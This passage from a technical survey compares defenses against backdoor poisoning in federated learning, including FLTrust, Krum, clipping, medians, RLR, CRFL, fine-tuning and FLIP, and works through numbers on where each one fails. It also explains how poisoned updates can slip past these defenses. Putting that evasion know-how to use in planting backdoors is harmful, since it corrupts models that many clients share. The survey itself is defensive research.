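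AlignIns (2025) uses direction in more detail, because a backdoor may depend on relatively few weights and barely change the overall angle of an update. The server compares the direction of each update with that of the global model. It also compares the signs of each update's largest entries with the signs that most clients' updates have at the same weights. If a client's four largest entries have the signs +, −, − and +, and most clients' updates have +, −, + and + at those weights, the client's agreement is 75 percent. The server rejects clients that are unusually far from the median on either check, then limits the length of the remaining updates. This defense assumes that most clients are honest and that honest clients mostly agree about which way the important weights should move.

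### Comparison with clean data: FLTrust

All these methods judge clients by comparing them with one another, so enough attackers can change what counts as normal. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, avoid this by giving the server a small clean dataset of its own, typically about 100 examples. In each round, the server trains the global model on this dataset just as a client would, which produces a reference update $\Delta_0$. It then combines the clients' updates as follows:

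$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_j T_j}\sum_i T_i\,\frac{\|\Delta_0\|}{\|\Delta_i\|}\,\Delta_i, \qquad T_i = \max(0, \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_0))$$

The trust score $T_i$ is the cosine similarity between a client's update and the reference, with negative values replaced by zero. If three clients have similarities of 0.8, 0.6 and −0.5, they get 57, 43 and 0 percent of the weight. The fraction in the middle rescales every update to the length of the reference, so an attacker gains nothing by enlarging one. Cao and colleagues also use it to enlarge small updates because they think these more often come from honest clients.

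The server leaves its own update out of the average because the clean dataset is small and may be unrepresentative. Cao and colleagues found that including this update with full trust could make the model worse.

FLTrust has the great advantage of not needing an honest majority of clients. Cao and colleagues prove a limit on its error for any number of malicious clients, but the proof assumes a strongly convex loss function (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), one step of local training, and client data drawn from the same distribution as the server's. Neural networks violate the first assumption, ordinary federated averaging usually violates the second, and non-IID client data violates the third, so the evidence for realistic systems is experimental.

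Cao and colleagues' main condition is that the clean dataset must not differ too much from the clients' data overall. This is easier in some applications than others. They mention that Google has its employees type on Gboard to create such data, and that a company can pay people to label digits. But a server coordinating hospitals may have no patient records it is allowed to use.

A client with unusual data can also lose all its influence, even if the server's dataset is clean and typical, because an update perpendicular to the server's gets a trust score of zero. A poisoned update can get a positive score, because a malicious client can learn both the ordinary task and the backdoor.

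### What the model has learned: DeepSight, BackdoorIndicator and MARS

Distances and angles are only indirect evidence of a backdoor. Three newer defenses examine the models that clients send back more closely.

DeepSight, from 2022, tries to infer what kind of data each client trained on. Training on many pictures of cars changes the part of the output layer that recognizes cars, so the size of the changes there roughly indicates which classes the client had. The server also feeds random inputs to each local model and compares the predictions with those of the global model. Local models trained on similar data should give similar results, even on random inputs.

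DeepSight uses these measurements to flag updates that seem to come from unusually narrow data, since an attacker's examples tend to concentrate on the target class. It also uses them to cluster similar clients, and rejects a cluster if too many of its members are flagged. It can therefore keep an update from an honest client with narrow data if most of that client's cluster looks normal. This filtering is meant to catch poisoned models with a large effect and may miss weaker ones, so the server also limits the length of the updates it accepts.

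In BackdoorIndicator (2024), the server trains the global model before sending it out, so that it gives chosen labels to some images unlike any in the real task. This in effect adds a harmless backdoor. Honest training tends to erase it, as it does a malicious one, but training another backdoor toward the same class tends to preserve it. When clients return their models, the server tests them on those images and rejects the ones that still give the chosen labels too often.

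The server can run the method without information about the trigger, which is an advantage. But the method relies on the assumption that triggered inputs look unlike ordinary training data. This is reasonable for a colored patch, but less so for a semantic trigger such as a green car. The assumption may also fail for optimized triggers, if Dao and colleagues are right that they resemble natural features of the target class.

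MARS (2025) argues that general statistics such as distance and angle are only loosely connected to backdoors. It instead calculates a "backdoor energy" for each neuron in a client's model, meant to measure how strongly that neuron contributes to a backdoor. It keeps only the highest values from each model, because a backdoor may affect few neurons and an average would hide them. The server then clusters the clients by the Wasserstein distance between these lists of values, which measures how far the values in one list would have to move to match another. MARS doesn't need clean data, but it works only if a backdoor produces high values in a few neurons and honest training on unusual data doesn't.

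### Consistency over time: FLDetector

FLDetector compares each client's update with what its past updates would predict. If a client's data stay the same, its next update should be fairly predictable from its last one and from how the global model has changed since. The server predicts every client's update each round and averages each client's prediction errors over recent rounds. If these averages fall into two clearly separate groups, the server removes the clients in the group with the larger errors.

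An honest client with unusual data can pass this test if its updates are unusual in the same way every round. The test detects a malicious client only if its updates are less consistent than those of honest clients. That is likely if the attacker keeps adjusting its uploads, but less certain if the client trains on the same poisoned data each time. Because the method needs a history for each client, it suits hospitals better than phones.

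### Why honest clients can look guilty

In the Krum example, the client that sent 5.0 could be the only hospital in the group that treats a rare disease. Its score would still be 28.90, and the server would throw away the only update that could teach the model about that disease.

Non-IID data can also lead Krum to select a malicious update. Suppose five honest clients send −4, −2, 0, 2 and 6, two malicious clients send 4.0 and 4.1, and the server is correctly configured for two attackers. The condition $2f+2<n$ holds ($6<7$), and each score uses three neighbors. The update 4.0 scores 8.01, while the best honest update, 2, scores 12.41. Krum therefore selects 4.0, although the honest average is only 0.4. Krum's guarantee does not apply here because the honest updates are too scattered, even though the number of attackers is within the limit.

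Fung and colleagues saw this in their experiments. When each honest client held examples of a single digit, the honest updates varied more than the sybils' updates, and Multi-Krum removed honest clients. It did so even though they gave it the exact number of sybils, which they note is unrealistically generous.

FoolsGold could in principle have the opposite problem, because it works better when honest clients differ from one another. Fung and colleagues tested this by varying how much the clients' data overlapped, from separate classes to a uniform mix. The attack succeeded less than 1 percent of the time in every case, because clients with the same mix of classes still trained on different random batches. But in another experiment, on network traffic data, FoolsGold wrongly penalized an honest client, which reduced the model's accuracy on that client's class.

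A looser threshold would reject fewer honest updates but admit more poisoned ones. Clean data can help only if they are representative, and a client's history can help only if the client takes part often.

### Rounds with too many attackers

Krum, FLAME and AlignIns all need enough honest clients in each round. A low share of attackers in the whole population doesn't guarantee this, because the server chooses clients at random. If $M$ of $N$ clients are malicious and the server draws $n$ of them, the probability of drawing exactly $k$ malicious clients is

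$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{M}{k}\binom{N-M}{n-k}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

The table applies this to the common set-up with 100 clients and 10 drawn per round. If four of the 10 are malicious, Krum's guarantee no longer holds. If five are malicious, FLAME's assumption of an honest majority also fails.

| Malicious clients among 100 | Rounds with 4 or more | Rounds with 5 or more | Rounds with 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
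| 10 | 0.82% | 0.07% | 0.003% |
| 20 | 11% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| 45 | 75% | 50% | 25% |

With 10 malicious clients, Krum's guarantee fails in 0.82 percent of rounds. Over 300 rounds, that is about 2.5 expected failures and a 92 percent chance of at least one. The attack may still fail in such a round, but one bad round can be enough to plant a lasting backdoor. The risk is lower for FLAME, which has an 18 percent chance of at least one round without an honest majority.

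Ali, Nepal and colleagues (2024) show in *Adversarially Guided Stateful Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Deep Learning* that when 45 of 100 clients are malicious, they can outnumber honest clients in a randomly selected round, and backdoor success against existing defenses jumps in those rounds. They designed AGSD to handle this. Random selection is realistic, but 45 percent is an extreme share for a large network of phones, and the problem is much smaller at 10 percent.

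AGSD first scales all updates to the same length and averages them into a provisional model, which may well contain the backdoor. It then divides the clients into two clusters. To decide which cluster to trust, it takes about 50 images and alters each one slightly to make the provisional model misclassify it. Ali and colleagues observed that backdoored models tend to assign such images to the attacker's target class with high confidence, while clean models make more varied mistakes and are less confident. The server uses this difference to compute a trust index $\gamma_i$ for each client and selects the cluster with the higher average, even if it is the smaller one.

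The server also keeps a trust history $\phi_i$ for each client, which it updates whenever that client takes part:

$$\phi_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} \phi_i + \gamma_i/\gamma_{\max} & \text{if the client is in the selected cluster} \\ \phi_i - (1 - \gamma_i/\gamma_{\max}) & \text{if it is in the rejected cluster} \end{cases}$$

Here $\gamma_{\max}$ is the highest trust index in the round. A client in the selected cluster counts toward the new model only if its history score is above zero. An honest client that ends up in the rejected cluster with a trust index at 90 percent of the maximum loses only 0.1, while a client at 20 percent loses 0.8. Honest clients can therefore recover from occasional rejections, and clients that repeatedly look malicious build up a negative score.

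The history matters most when there is no good cluster to choose. In one test, 85 of the 100 clients were malicious, so in some rounds the server sampled only malicious clients. Any cluster it selected was then malicious, but most of the cluster's members had negative histories, so the server ignored them. The attack succeeded less than 15 percent of the time.

In a large network of phones, almost no client would have a trust history, so AGSD would have to rely on the trust index alone.

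Ali and colleagues report two other drawbacks of AGSD. A training round took about five times as long on GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs in 43 classes, with little slowdown on simpler datasets. AGSD is also more sensitive to non-IID data than its rivals. They report a worst accuracy loss of 5 percent in their main tests, but its accuracy fell to 9 percent in a very uneven split, where 70 percent of a class's images went to one group of clients. When the server used images from a different dataset for its checks, accuracy was 54 percent and the backdoor worked 45 percent of the time. Multi-Krum and FLAME kept their accuracy above 90 percent in the same split, but the backdoor succeeded at least 96 percent of the time against both.

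## Server-side defenses that limit every update or repair the model

A filter can reject an update from an honest hospital because its patients are unusual. Other server-side defenses avoid this by not singling out any client. The server either applies one rule to every update so that no client can change the model much in a single round, or accepts the updates and tries to clean the model afterwards. The median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median are borderline cases because they also discount outlying values.

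We can apply such rules to the five updates from the Krum example, where four clients send 0.7, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 (average 1.025) and the fifth sends 5.0.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 9.1 / 5 | 1.82 |
| Clipping at 1.5 | (0.7 + 1.0 + 1.1 + 1.3 + 1.5) / 5 | 1.12 |
| Median | The middle value | 1.1 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one value at each end | (1.0 + 1.1 + 1.3) / 3 | 1.13 |

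Krum also gives 1.1, but by choosing one client's whole update. The last three results would be the same if the fifth client sent 1.5 or 5,000. An attacker therefore has the same effect whether it stays just inside the limit or goes far beyond it.

### Clipping and weak differential privacy

Norm clipping shrinks any update that is longer than a limit $M$:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\Delta_k}{\max(1,\ \|\Delta_k\|/M)}$$

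The length $\|\Delta_k\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an update changes two weights by 3 and 4, its length is 5, and clipping it to 1.5 reduces the changes to 0.9 and 1.2 while keeping the direction the same. With clipping, no client can move the average by more than $M/m$ in one round.

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tested a limit on the length of each client's update, using handwritten digits from 3,383 people and 30 clients per round. The attacker controlled one client in every round, knew the limit, and wanted the model to read certain people's 7s as 1s. In most rounds, 90 percent of honest updates were shorter than 2. A limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of main-task accuracy, but a limit of 5 did not stop it.

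Weak differential privacy adds a little Gaussian noise after clipping. With the clipping limit at 5, the noise weakened the backdoor more than clipping alone did and barely affected accuracy. This is plausibly because honest clients repair the damage to the ordinary task in later rounds, while only the attacker has reason to repair the backdoor. The name is misleading, because proper differential privacy needs much more noise. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) concludes that the weak version gives participants no reasonable privacy protection.

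Sun and colleagues say they have no method for choosing the limit or the amount of noise, and they suspect that better attacks exist within the limit. Under secure aggregation, clients would have to prove cryptographically that their updates are within the limit, and in 2019 researchers were still looking for an efficient way to do this. Anyone copying the experiment would also have to decide how much noise to add, because the text gives 0.025 as the variance of the noise but the figure gives it as the standard deviation. If the text is right, the standard deviation is about six times the value in the figure.

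*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* later repeated the test on text, with less encouraging results. Clipping alone left backdoor accuracy at 60 to 70 percent on three tasks using Reddit comments and at 43 percent on a collection of tweets. Adding noise lowered it to 35 percent on the tweets and by only about five percentage points on two of the Reddit tasks.

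In *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*, Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020) found that clipping and light noise did not weaken the backdoor. They trained a classifier on pictures of clothing, with 10 percent of clients malicious and a small plus sign as the trigger. Honest updates had a length of about 6, so a clipping limit of 4 shortened them too, but the backdoor still succeeded 100 percent of the time.

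The disagreement probably comes from a difference between the two attacks. Sun and colleagues' attacker enlarges its update, which clipping prevents. Honest clients in their experiment may also hold correctly labeled copies of the targeted digits, in which case their training works against the backdoor. Ozdayi and colleagues' trigger is a plus sign in the corner of the picture, which no honest client's data contains. They point out that attackers using such a trigger don't need to enlarge their updates.

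Heavier noise weakened some triggers but also reduced main-task accuracy. With a limit of 6 and the strongest noise tested, a square trigger's success rate fell from 93 to 25 percent, while main-task accuracy fell from 93.4 to 85.3 percent. The plus-sign trigger still worked 92 percent of the time. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already reported a similar trade-off for differential privacy in word prediction, where settings strict enough to stop the backdoor greatly reduced main-task accuracy.

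### Medians instead of averages

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analyzed two rules that treat each weight in the model separately. For weight $j$, the server computes one of the following:

$$\Delta_j^{\text{med}} = \operatorname{median}(\Delta_{1,j},\dots,\Delta_{m,j}), \qquad \Delta_j^{\text{trim}} = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)m}\sum_{k \in U_j}\Delta_{k,j}$$

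The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest fraction $\beta$ of the values, and $U_j$ is the set of clients whose values remain. To be safe, $\beta$ must be at least the share of malicious clients, so the server needs to know an upper bound on that share. Trimming much more than necessary weakens the guarantee. The median doesn't require this bound, but it still needs an honest majority.

In a test with 40 machines, two of which trained on wrong digit labels, accuracy fell from 88.0 to 76.8 percent with plain averaging, but only to 87.2 percent with the median and 86.9 percent with the trimmed mean. This is good evidence that the median and trimmed mean work against attacks that damage the whole model, but it isn't evidence that they stop backdoors, which don't reduce overall accuracy.

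The proofs also assume that all clients draw their data from the same distribution. Even then, an attacker can cause some error. Yin and colleagues show that no aggregation rule can guarantee an error much below $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$, where $\alpha$ is the share of clients that are malicious and $n$ is the number of examples per client, so halving this term requires four times as much data from every client.

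Large models make the problem worse. An attacker may shift the median of each weight only slightly, but it can choose the direction of every shift. If it shifts each of a million weights by 0.001, the model moves a Euclidean distance of 1. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) shows that, assuming only that the spread of the updates is limited, the worst-case error of both rules grows with the square root of the number of weights. The best possible rules avoid this growth.

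When data is non-IID, the median and trimmed mean can also discard useful updates from honest clients. Suppose only one client in five uses a certain word, so the updates to one of that word's weights are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.8. The average is 0.16, but the median and trimmed mean are both 0, so the model never learns from that client's use of the word.

On the clothing pictures, which Ozdayi and colleagues divided evenly and at random among clients, the backdoor still succeeded 100 percent of the time when the server used the median alone. The median did much better on handwriting divided by writer, where, combined with clipping, it reduced the success of a copyright-logo trigger to 0.1 percent. Accuracy was 96.5 percent, compared with 98.5 percent for plain averaging without an attack. The 0.1 percent figure comes from a table that reports only the most successful settings for each trigger,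 and a server operator who doesn't know the trigger can't choose settings that way.

The geometric median treats an update as a whole. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, call their method RFA. It looks for the point with the smallest total distance to all the clients' models:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \sum_k \alpha_k \|z - w_k\|$$

Here $w_k$ is client $k$'s model and $\alpha_k$ is its weight, which depends on how much data the client has. The result can withstand corruption of less than half the total weight, so a client that overstates its dataset size would use up more of this tolerance.

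There is no direct formula for $z^*$, so RFA finds it in steps. It starts from an estimate $z$, divides each client's weight by the distance between that client's update and $z$, and takes the new weighted average of the updates as the next estimate. A small minimum distance prevents division by zero. If RFA starts from the plain average of the five updates above, the first step cuts the fifth client's share from 20 to about 5 percent and moves the estimate from 1.82 to 1.30. The exact answer is the ordinary median, 1.1, because each update in this example is a single number. Pillutla and colleagues used three steps per round in their experiments.

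Each step is only a weighted average, so RFA works with secure aggregation, but it requires three times as much communication. Because the server can't see the clients' models, clients have to calculate their own distances, and a malicious client could lie about its distance. Pillutla and colleagues exclude this case, and state that no rule built only from secure averages can withstand it. Their tests involved corrupted data and updates but no backdoors. RFA improved a linear model's accuracy when data was corrupted, but neural networks did about as well with plain averaging.

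### Voting on each weight

Ozdayi and colleagues' own defense is the robust learning rate, or RLR. It rests on the idea that the malicious and honest clients will disagree about the direction in which at least some weights should move. The server adds up the signs of the clients' updates for each weight and compares the total with a threshold $\theta$:

$$\eta_j = \begin{cases} \eta & \text{if } \left|\sum_k \operatorname{sgn}(\Delta_{k,j})\right| \ge \theta \\ -\eta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

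It then multiplies the average update to weight $j$ by $\eta_j$. If too few clients agree, the weight moves in the opposite direction.

Suppose two of ten clients are malicious and the threshold is 4. For a weight that hardly matters to the ordinary task, four honest clients send +0.01, four send −0.01, and both malicious clients send +0.10. The signs add up to $6-4=2$, which is below the threshold, so the server reverses the average update of +0.02. With a server learning rate of 1, it changes the weight by −0.02. For another weight, all eight honest clients send positive changes and the two malicious clients send negative ones. The signs add up to 6, so the server takes the ordinary step.

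Ozdayi and colleagues say that choosing the threshold is not trivial. They give a range from one more than the number of malicious clients to the number of honest ones, which is 3 to 8 in this example. The top of that range looks too high, because with a threshold of 8, the two malicious votes in the second case would make the server reverse a step that every honest client voted for.

On the clothing pictures, RLR reduced the plus-sign backdoor from 100 percent to zero, while accuracy fell from 93.4 to 92.9 percent. On the handwriting data, where honest clients disagree more, it also reduced the backdoor to zero, but accuracy fell from 98.5 to 95.2 percent. The loss of accuracy also grows with the number of attackers, because the server has to require more agreement. With 40 percent of clients malicious, RLR still stopped the backdoor on the clothing pictures, but accuracy was only 82.5 percent.

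One of the many clothing runs contradicts the general result. With a copyright logo as the trigger and no clipping or noise, the backdoor succeeded 98.7 percent of the time despite RLR. The success rate was zero in nearly identical runs with a trace of noise, so the 98.7 percent may be a misprint. Ozdayi and colleagues don't comment on it.

RLR also slows training. To avoid some of the delay, Ozdayi and colleagues tried turning it on only when the model was nearly trained. On the clothing pictures, this took about 80 rounds to remove a backdoor that had been working 100 percent of the time. On the handwriting data, the backdoor's success rate fell from 99 to 2 percent, then climbed back to 45 percent. Raising the threshold from 7 to 8 held it at 1.4 percent, with accuracy of 93.4 percent.

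### CRFL's certificate

All the evidence so far that these defenses work comes from tests against particular attacks. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proves that certain attacks can't change certain predictions. In each round, the server averages the updates, scales down the model's parameters if their norm exceeds a limit, and adds Gaussian noise. After training, it makes many copies of the final model, adds different noise to each, and decides every prediction by majority vote. The experiments used 1,000 copies, so each prediction required 1,000 model runs.

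The certificate applies to one input at a time. It guarantees that the vote would have been the same if the attackers had never poisoned their data, provided that their trigger was smaller than a certain radius. It doesn't guarantee that the prediction is correct, since a clean model can be wrong too. If all the attackers are alike, the radius simplifies to

$$\mathrm{RAD} = \frac{\sigma}{R\,L\,a\,s\,\tau\,\eta\,r}\,\sqrt{\frac{-\ln\left(1-(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B})^2\right)}{2C}}$$

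The noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are cautious estimates of the vote shares of the first and second choices. $R$ is the number of attackers. Each attacker has weight $a$ in the average, multiplies its update by $s$, and trains for $\tau$ steps at learning rate $\eta$ on data in which a share $r$ of the examples is poisoned. $L$ measures how sensitive training is to changes in the data. $C$ is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as more honest rounds follow the attack.

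The radius is the length of the change the trigger makes to an image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white is a change of length 1, and drawing a nine-pixel white plus sign on a black background is a change of length 3.

Xie and colleagues' settings for handwritten digits have 20 clients and one attacker, which enlarges its update tenfold and poisons 5 percent of its examples. If the first choice gets 70 percent of the vote and the second gets 10 percent, the formula gives a radius of about 1.3. Even a unanimous vote of 1,000 copies gives only about 2.0, because the server must allow for sampling error. The certificate would therefore cover a single white pixel but not the plus sign. A second identical attacker would halve the radius. The triggers in the experiments were much smaller, at 0.1.

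The limit exists because the proof relies on bounding how far the poisoned model can drift from the clean one, and a larger trigger allows more drift. Beyond the radius, the noise no longer hides the difference well enough to guarantee the same vote. A larger trigger may still fail, but the proof can't rule out that it will succeed.

The proof also assumes that the loss function is convex and that all attackers strike once, in the same round. Xie and colleagues tested only logistic regression, which is far simpler than the neural networks in most backdoor research, and they note that how to calculate $L$ efficiently for neural networks is an open question. They suggest extending the proof to repeated attacks at fixed intervals, but don't test this. In their experiments, they count only the change to the image, although the theorem also counts the change to its label. Since a backdoor depends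 on relabeling the triggered images, the protection is weaker than the reported radii suggest.

In theory, the radius grows without bound as honest rounds accumulate. It did not in the experiments, because the limit on the model's length was hundreds of times larger than the noise, so $C$ was practically 1. More noise gives a larger radius but a less accurate model. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) describes a test in which the noise needed to stop one attack in most rounds nearly halved the model's main-task accuracy.

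### Fine-tuning and the size of the malicious change

In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain why bounds and repairs tend to fail against different attacks. They describe an attack by its deviation $\delta$, the distance between the average poisoned update and the average honest one. Any bound must let ordinary updates through for the model to learn, so it also lets through malicious updates that are small enough. With ten clients and a clipping limit of 1.5, one malicious client can move the model by up to 0.15 per round. Honest training may undo this, but if the trigger is rare, the small changes can build up over many rounds.

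Small changes are easier to repair. In fine-tuning, the server trains the global model further on its own clean data and moves it part or all of the way toward the result:

$$w' = (1-\gamma)\,w + \gamma\,T(w, D_{\text{clean}})$$

Here $T(w, D_{\text{clean}})$ is the model after the extra training, and $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. If training on clean data moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.40 and $\gamma$ is 0.5, the new weight is 0.45. A survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes repair as happening after federated training ends, but a server can also fine-tune after each round.

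Clean data doesn't contain the trigger, so fine-tuning on it never directly trains the model to ignore the trigger. The backdoor weakens only because the weights move toward those of a model trained on clean data alone. If the attack changed the weights only slightly, a few steps may be enough. A deeply embedded backdoor takes many more steps, and by then fine-tuning may have largely replaced what the model learned from the clients with what it can learn from the server's small dataset. Fenaux and colleagues note that a server can always remove a backdoor by resetting the model to random weights, but the model would then be useless.

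They assume that the server has clean data equal to 1 to 4 percent of the total. In one experiment this was 2,000 images, slightly less than the average client's 2,400, so the server was in effect an additional, trusted client. With much more data, it could train a good model without any clients. Dao and colleagues' objection to clean data on the server applies here, as it does to FLTrust.

Fine-tuning can also ruin the model. Fenaux and colleagues first tried super-fine-tuning, a method from centralized training that starts with very high learning rates. In federated models, it often made the training steps grow out of control and destroyed the weights. They fixed this by limiting the size of each step, but the limit has to be tuned, and its best value depends mostly on the number of clean examples. Their version removed a patch backdoor planted by one client in 20 when the attacker did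 not try to adapt to the defense. They recommend combining fine-tuning with a bound or filter, so that the bound or filter removes the large changes and fine-tuning removes the small ones.

### Pruning

Pruning removes the neurons that are least active on clean data. A server with its own clean data can prune without relying on clients' measurements, and it stops when accuracy on that data falls too far. If four neurons have average activities of 2.1, 1.4, 0.9 and 0.02, the server would remove the fourth first.

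The method assumes that the backdoor sits in neurons that the ordinary task hardly uses. Sun and colleagues mention the related conjecture that backdoors use a network's spare capacity, but leave the effect of model size as an open question. If the conjecture is right, pruning a large network should reduce its accuracy only slightly. But if the backdoor shares neurons with the ordinary task, the server must either leave the backdoor in place or remove neurons the model needs. Low activity is also weak evidence of a backdoor, because a neuron that responds only to a rare disease would be inactive on most clean data too.

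### Unlearning a known attacker

If the server discovers which client was malicious, it can try to remove that client's influence. The surest method is to train the model again from the beginning without the attacker, which costs as much as the original training. A cheaper method is to subtract the attacker's past updates from the final model:

$$w' = w_T - \sum_{t} a_t\,\Delta_t^{\text{attacker}}$$

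Here $w_T$ is the final model and $a_t$ is the attacker's weight in the average in round $t$. The subtraction is only approximate, because honest clients trained on a model that already contained the attacker's changes. Suppose the attacker raised a parameter by 0.5, and honest clients later lowered it by 0.4 because the change hurt the ordinary task. Subtracting 0.5 leaves the parameter 0.4 lower than before the attack. Errors like this reduce main-task accuracy, so the server usually has to train the model further, with clean data or with the remaining clients.

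FedRecover avoids full retraining, but the history of updates it needs can be very large. For a small network with 1.2 million weights, like the one Ozdayi and colleagues used, each update takes up about 4.8 megabytes. If 1,000 phones take part in each of 1,000 rounds, the server has to store 4.8 terabytes of individual updates. It couldn't collect this history under secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server.

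Unlearning also requires the server to identify every attacker. If two clients planted the same backdoor and the server finds only one, the other's changes stay in the model.

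## Client-side defenses that change how honest clients train

Unlike unlearning, client-side defenses work even if nobody has identified the attackers. If honest clients' local training weakens a backdoor, the server adds that correction to the global model along with everything else they learned.

Ordinary training already erases many backdoors this way, but often slowly. A simple approximation shows why. Suppose an attack has moved the model's weights by a small amount $\delta$. After one step of honest training, the remaining displacement is

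$$\delta' \approx (I - \eta H)\,\delta$$

Here $\eta$ is the honest clients' learning rate and $I$ is the identity matrix. The Hessian $H$ describes how the slope of the honest clients' loss changes as the weights move. For a single weight, $H$ is a number $h$, the curvature of the loss. If $\eta h = 0.5$, the displacement halves each step, so about 6 percent remains after four steps. If $h = 0$, the attacker's change doesn't affect the slope, so honest training never corrects that change.

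### Weights that honest training doesn't correct

*FL-WBC* (2021) attributes the lasting effects of an attack to the kernel of the Hessian, the directions of zero curvature in which $H\delta = 0$. This fits what Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw in word prediction, where honest clients barely disturb the embeddings of words they never type. Under FL-WBC, honest clients add Laplace noise in the kernel's directions while they train.

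The noise is as likely to push a weight further from its original value as back toward it, so it doesn't directly undo the attack. It may still break a backdoor that depends on fairly exact weight values, and accuracy on the ordinary task should drop little if that task hardly depends on those weights.

The FL-WBC paper proves a limit on the effect of poisoning and that FedAvg still converges when clients add the noise. In experiments on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, robust aggregation alone failed against extremely strong attacks, and combining it with FL-WBC made the model more robust.

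LeadFL (2023) also uses the Hessian, but it adds a penalty to honest clients' training objective instead of adding noise. *FedBAP* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as more stable gradients and less influence for malicious updates. The equation above suggests why such a penalty could help, since training that avoids flat directions leaves fewer directions in which an attack can persist. However, if the curvature is so high that $\eta h$ is above 2, every step overshoots and the displacement grows.

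*FedDefender* (Park, 2023) combines two other changes to local training. Clients look for weights that tolerate noise and use the global model's predictions in a way meant to limit what they learn from it if it is corrupted. Park designed the method for cases where the server fails to identify the attackers, and it can run alongside any server-side defense.

### Local differential privacy

With local differential privacy, each client randomizes its update before uploading it. A randomizing procedure $A$ satisfies the definition with parameter $\varepsilon$ if, for any two possible inputs $u$ and $u'$ and any set of outputs $S$,

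$$\Pr[A(u) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(u') \in S]$$

Changing the client's input can raise the probability of any result by at most 11 percent when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, but can multiply that probability by 20 when $\varepsilon$ is 3.

With this procedure, a poisoned input can only slightly change what the server receives, but an attacker who fully controls a client can skip it. The only protection left is then the honest clients' noise, which disturbs both the backdoor and the ordinary task. The test results for weak differential privacy don't apply here, because in those tests the server clips every update, including the attacker's.

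Local noise also reduces accuracy more than noise added by a trusted server. Each client must add enough noise to hide its own update, while the server only needs enough to hide one client's effect on the average. For similar protection with $m$ clients, local noise leaves the average with roughly $\sqrt{m}$ times more noise, or about 3 times for 10 clients and 32 times for 1,000.

### FLIP: training against reconstructed triggers

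Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *FLIP*, have honest clients guess what the trigger looks like and train the model to ignore it:

1. A client picks a pair of classes, such as cat and bird, and searches for the smallest patch that makes the global model label its cats as birds.
2. It puts the patch on its cat pictures, keeps the label "cat", and trains on them together with its ordinary data.
3. It uploads the update, and the server aggregates as usual.
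4. When the model is in use, whoever runs it rejects any input for which the model's highest class probability is below a threshold.

In the first step, the client looks for a mask $m$ and a pattern $p$ that minimize

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f((1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot p),\, y_{\text{target}}\big) + \alpha\,\|m\|_1$$

The mask sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. For example, if a pixel is 0.2, the pattern there is 1.0, and the mask is 0.9, the new value is 0.92. The first term rewards patches that make the model $f$ choose the target class, and the second rewards small patches. If the model has a backdoor, an unusually small patch should trigger the attacker's target class, so the search has a good chance of finding something like the real trigger.

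Ten classes make 90 ordered pairs, and searching all of them would be slow. Each client therefore first finds one patch per target class and uses the results to choose pairs. The client stores what it learns for the next time the server selects it. If it has more than five images of each class in a pair, it trains in both directions.

Zhang, Tao and colleagues simulated 100 clients with non-IID data. In their harder test, the attack began after the model had converged, and each round included four malicious and six honest clients. The table shows ASR followed by main-task accuracy, both in percent. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.

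| Defense | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 98.7 | 100 / 80.4 | 84.7 / 77.8 |
| Krum | 0.1 / 97.6 | 20.0 / 73.2 | 18.8 / 40.3 |
| FLTrust | 20.6 / 92.0 | 35.4 / 74.6 | 68.7 / 74.9 |
| FLIP without rejecting inputs | 22.4 / 97.2 | 30.7 / 78.8 | 52.5 / 75.3 |
| FLIP | 1.9 / 96.6 | 17.7 / 73.0 | 22.9 / 71.3 |
| FLIP, attacker knows the defense | 0.6 / 96.8 | 18.9 / 73.4 | 14.0 / 60.1 |

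The FLIP paper states that all the existing defenses failed in this test, but its results for Krum contradict this. Krum did better than FLIP on both measures for MNIST and about equally well on Fashion-MNIST, even though four attackers out of ten is more than Krum's guarantee allows. FLIP was clearly better on CIFAR-10, where Krum nearly halved the model's accuracy. The other baselines, which included RFA, FoolsGold, the median and the trimmed mean, mostly left the ASR above 60 percent.

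In an easier test, where each attacker took part in only one round, FLIP reduced the ASR on CIFAR-10 from 80.5 to 7.8 percent. The trimmed mean reduced it further, to 5.8 percent, and had higher accuracy (80.0 percent, against 73.4 for FLIP), so FLIP was not worth using there.

The client-side part of FLIP contributes less than the headline results imply. On CIFAR-10, training against reconstructed triggers reduced the ASR only to 52.5 percent, and the rest of the reduction came from rejecting low-confidence inputs. Rejection alone barely helped, leaving the ASR at 83.1 percent. The confidence threshold also has to suit the application, because the model gives no answer for rejected inputs. On MNIST, raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced the ASR from 1.9 to 0.9 percent but also reduced accuracy from 96.6 to 88.9 percent.

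The quality of the reconstructed trigger matters too. In the single-round test on CIFAR-10, training with randomly shaped patches had no effect, while training with the attacker's real trigger cut the ASR to 2.6 percent and lowered accuracy by only half a point.

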